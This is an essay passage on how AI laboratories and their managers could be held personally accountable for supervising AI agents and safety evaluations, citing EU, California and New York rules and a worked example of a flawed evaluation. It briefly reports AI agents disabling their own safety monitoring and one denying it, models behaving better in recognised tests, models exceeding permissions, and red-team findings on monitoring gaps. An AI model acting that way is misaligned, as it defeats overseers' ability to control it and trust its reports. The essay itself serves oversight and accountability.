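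Google DeepMind gave a different measure in October 2026. AI wrote most of its production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This is compatible with Anthropic's 90%, because a person can steer a change that AI writes. It also implies that about one change in eight needed no human steering or contribution. The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

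Supervisors may also be losing their advantage in judgment. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A research lead who overrules a capable agent may therefore make the work worse, and not every decision to trust the agent is careless.

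### Who is answerable today?

The European Union comes closest to asking for named managers. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed it. Signatories promise to define who manages "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models, at every level of the company. The Code describes one arrangement that would be enough:

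- A committee of the board oversees how the company manages these risks.
- The executives who run research or product development own the risks that their work creates. They can give managers below them responsibility for particular research areas or products.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work, and must not run any of the activities that create the risk.
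- An internal or external auditor checks whether the arrangement works and reports to the board.

The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, a sensible protection against naming a manager who has no means of preventing harm. But if the head of research neglects the job, the European Commission can fine only the company, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

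California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must cover the company's internal governance and the risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the company. The law bars retaliation against employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents when they report certain dangers, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so. It does not penalize their managers for ignoring those reports.

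New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will give large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have made each developer designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced much of that text with rules modelled on California's, and the penalties fall on the developer.

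Laboratories have themselves created some roles with responsibility for safety decisions. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties have included approving major training and deployment decisions and telling the board about serious breaches of its safety policy. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on severe risks and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. These arrangements make it clear whom to question, but each company decides whether to penalize the people it employs in these roles.

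Under older laws, the directors of a company that lists its shares in the United States, and the executives who sign its registration statement, can still be personally liable to investors for important false statements in it. Their main defence is that they made a reasonable investigation. An Anthropic executive who signed the filing therefore has a clearer personal duty to check the company's figures about AI-written code than to check how well anyone supervises that code.

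Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed new legislation in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require laboratories to assess risks and accept outside testing and evaluators, and would let governments block risky training. The proposals would give companies and governments more responsibility, but leave open which manager inside a laboratory should answer for a poor assessment.

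### How a laboratory differs from a law firm

Anyone with a legal database can check whether a cited case exists, but an outsider checking a laboratory's safety evaluation may need the model, the test questions, the grading program and the records of each run. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that information about AI risks comes mainly from the companies.

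Outside reviewers can find mistakes when a company gives them access. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in which the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a negative answer, and that the survey was too small and too crude to reveal much about the risk. It agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had since appeared. Anthropic shared non-public material for the review, whereas a law firm's opponent can find a fake case citation without the firm's private material.

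Later in the year, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks, and METR took no payment. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping its competitors. Readers therefore cannot fully check METR's conclusions.

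Some disputes in a laboratory also have no clear answer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models in July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Fining a manager for making the wrong call on such a question would be harsh, but it would be reasonable to require the manager to record the evidence and explain the decision.

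Harm from a laboratory's mistake may also take longer to appear. A judge may find an invented case within weeks of the filing, but a flawed safety evaluation could go unnoticed for months while people use the model, or perhaps forever if nothing goes wrong. By the time something does go wrong, the research lead may work elsewhere and the laboratory may have replaced the model several times.

A law firm's mistake mostly hurts its client and its opponent, who both know which firm was involved and have a reason to complain. A laboratory's mistake could hurt people who have never dealt with it, and who therefore cannot protect themselves by choosing a more careful laboratory or negotiating better terms. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

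The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, a thousandth of the harm from a $1 billion accident. Under the European maximum, a company with €50 billion in turnover could be fined €1.5 billion, which might match the harm from a serious accident but not from a much worse one. No fine on an individual manager could come close to the harm from either.

But a penalty for skipping a check doesn't have to match the full harm of a disaster. Suppose skipping one check adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster. Each skipped check then causes $100,000 of harm on average. If inspectors find half of the skipped checks, a penalty of $200,000 for each one they find would give the manager the right incentive, and a laboratory could collect that from a bonus or an award of shares. If the manager paid only after a disaster, the penalty would have to be $10 billion. Nobody knows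 these probabilities well, but with a gap this large, process accountability is the better choice, as it is for other rare disasters.

AI agents also differ from junior lawyers in how they respond to supervision. An associate may work more carefully when a partner is watching, but an AI system may recognise a staged test and behave better in it than in ordinary work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists this awareness among the issues with the company's tests. A supervisor can't rely on an agent's account of its work either. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one denied doing so.

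The monitoring needs checking too. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), an October 2026 review published by METR, found gaps in how OpenAI watched its internal agents. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim. An executive who relied on the monitoring before the review could have acted reasonably, but one who ignored the findings afterwards would have a much weaker defence, as John Park did after the letter about his Philadelphia warehouse.

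### A safety evaluation that goes wrong

Suppose a research lead uses 12 AI agents to test how often a new model exceeds its permissions during long coding tasks. The agents write 2,000 tasks, run the model on them and grade the results. They report that the model exceeded its permissions in 10 tasks, or 0.5%. The laboratory's limit is 2%, so the head of research approves the model for use throughout the company.

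Three months later, an engineer discovers that 1,600 of the runs had crashed before the model did anything, and that the grading program had counted them as safe. The model had overstepped in 10 of the 400 runs that finished, or 2.5%, and should have failed.

The research lead directed the agents and could have looked at their work. The head of research saw only a summary, but decided how much time and help the lead had. A duty to take reasonable steps should require different things of each.

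| Stage | The research lead | The head of research |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Writes down what the test measures, how to treat unfinished runs and which result would fail the model | Names the lead as owner, provides time and reviewers, and sets who may stop the approval |
| During | Keeps full logs, investigates odd results and has someone recheck a random sample | Asks what the recheck found before approving the model |
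| After | Reports the error, reruns the test and checks other tests that used the same program | Restricts the model if necessary, corrects earlier statements and protects whoever reported the error |

The written plan matters because crashed runs are harder to excuse once somebody has decided how to count them. OpenAI argues for something similar on a larger scale in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). It says structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company hopes to work towards safety cases like those in aviation and nuclear power, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about a system's risks.

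The head of research also has to choose a workload that one person can handle. Fan-out suggests that nobody can review everything 12 busy agents produce, so the plan should specify which results a person will read. The lead should be able to delay the approval until the recheck is finished. If the head of research overrules the lead, a written record of the reasons would later show who took the risk.

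The lead should store the logs where the agents cannot change them. A second person should then read the full logs of a random sample of runs, rather than the agents' summaries. Because 80% of the runs had crashed, a sample of three would have had a 99% chance of including at least one crashed run.

A subtler error would be harder to find. Suppose all 2,000 runs had finished, but the grading program had missed 40 cases in which the model overstepped. The true rate would again be 2.5%. A reviewer who reread 30 random runs would have only a 45% chance of seeing at least one missed case, and would need to reread about 149 for a 95% chance. At ten minutes each, that would take about 25 hours, which is reasonable for a decision about a model that the whole company will use, but probably not for every small experiment.

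Using another AI agent for the recheck would be cheaper, but copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If the first grader misses 10% of violations and a second grader independently misses 10%, only 1% get past both, but if the second is a copy that misses 80% of the violations the first one missed, 8% do. Using a different model as the second grader would help, as would having a person reread some of the runs on which both graders agreed.

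Staged tests are still useful for measuring how many violations the graders catch. OpenAI already tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits its internal traffic, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). These methods resemble planted errors and random re-review, so a duty to use them would require work that is already familiar to laboratories. It would also make a particular manager accountable if nobody did that work, which would be new.

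After the engineer finds the mistake, responding quickly matters more than assigning blame. The lead should tell the head of research within a day, and the head should limit what the model can do until someone has repeated the failed runs. The engineer should not suffer for raising the problem. The lead should also face no penalty for the original mistake if they reported it promptly and had not hidden or ignored earlier warnings.

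The company may need to correct what it has told outsiders. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. If the evaluation had supported a statement about catastrophic risk, a record of the recheck would be useful evidence. OpenAI has also set up a voluntary process for investigating and disclosing cases in which its models misbehave, and it published six reports when it announced the process in September 2026 (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). A similar process could cover serious errors in the evaluations themselves, since a laboratory can discover that it measured a model's behaviour wrongly even if the behaviour hasn't changed.

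With these records, an investigator could distinguish cases that look the same from the result alone. If the lead had time to read a few runs but read none, the lead fell short. If the head of research allowed two days for an evaluation that needed two weeks and refused the lead's request for a reviewer, the head is more to blame. If somebody reread 149 runs and missed a subtle error through bad luck, neither the lead nor the head should be penalised.

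### Why personal responsibility could help

A laboratory benefits sooner from releasing a model than from delaying it to reread the logs. A manager who might lose a bonus or a job for skipping the recheck has a reason to resist pressure to release, and can tell impatient colleagues that the decision is not theirs alone. The manager has few other incentives to recheck, because the people who might be harmed usually have no dealings with the manager.

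Major approvals are also much rarer than code changes. Nobody can carefully sign thousands of changes a day, but a head of research could spend a day questioning the evidence before each important decision about a model. This would be more like a British audit partner signing an opinion, a practice that may have improved audits, than an engineer approving an agent's requests.

Naming the owner would also keep each team from assuming that another had checked the grading program. A laboratory could borrow the statement of responsibilities from Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime without waiting for a law.

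There is a little evidence that scrutiny changes laboratories' safety reports. In May 2026, METR said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its February risk report in line with an updated review. Anthropic was responding to outside reviewers, no manager faced a penalty, and a better report does not necessarily mean a safer model. But the case shows that somebody at the laboratory could correct weaknesses once a reviewer had pointed them out.

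Managers' personal responsibility would be more credible if outsiders had regular access to the laboratory. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices and report incidents. If they also reread a random sample of evaluations, they would have a real chance of catching a manager who skipped the recheck, even if the model caused no harm.

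### Caution, concealment and empty sign-offs

The first danger is that managers would protect themselves by testing less. If the research lead stopped using agents, people might have time to run 200 tasks instead of 2,000. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 tasks. The laboratory would have an 86% chance of seeing it at least once in 2,000 tasks but only an 18% chance in 200. The lead could defend every result in the smaller evaluation, but the laboratory would know less about the model.

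Liability could also punish people for looking for problems, because a research lead can get a safety evaluation wrong only by running one. The duty should therefore fall first on the executive who decides to train or use the model, who would have to show that someone had evaluated it properly. An executive who commissioned no tests would then be worse off than one whose tests were flawed. The EU Code assigns responsibility well, because it gives ownership of a risk to the executives whose work creates it.

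Concealment may be a greater danger in a laboratory than in a law firm because outsiders are less likely to find the error. The research lead who learns about the crashed runs after three months could fix the grading program and tell no one. A heavier penalty for the mistake would make silence more tempting. Danish air traffic controllers reported far more incidents once the law protected them from punishment. A laboratory should reserve its harshest penalties for deleting logs, ignoring warnings and retaliating against people who report errors. It should also let staff report errors to someone outside the lead's team.

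Safety documents could become a formality too. Agents can write a long, persuasive safety case in minutes, and a busy head of research might sign it after reading the first page. More documentation would not help unless someone tested its claims. An outside evaluator could pick one claim at random and ask the head of research to show the runs behind it. In the example, asking to see any ten of the runs that the program had graded as safe would almost certainly have exposed the mistake.

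As with the online shop's agents, personal responsibility is easier to justify for the executive, who controls the workload and the budget for review, than for the research lead. A research lead should still answer for ignoring the agreed checks or hiding a known error. But outsiders still depend on laboratories for access, so if a laboratory introduced personal penalties before allowing independent inspection, reported errors could fall without its models becoming any safer.
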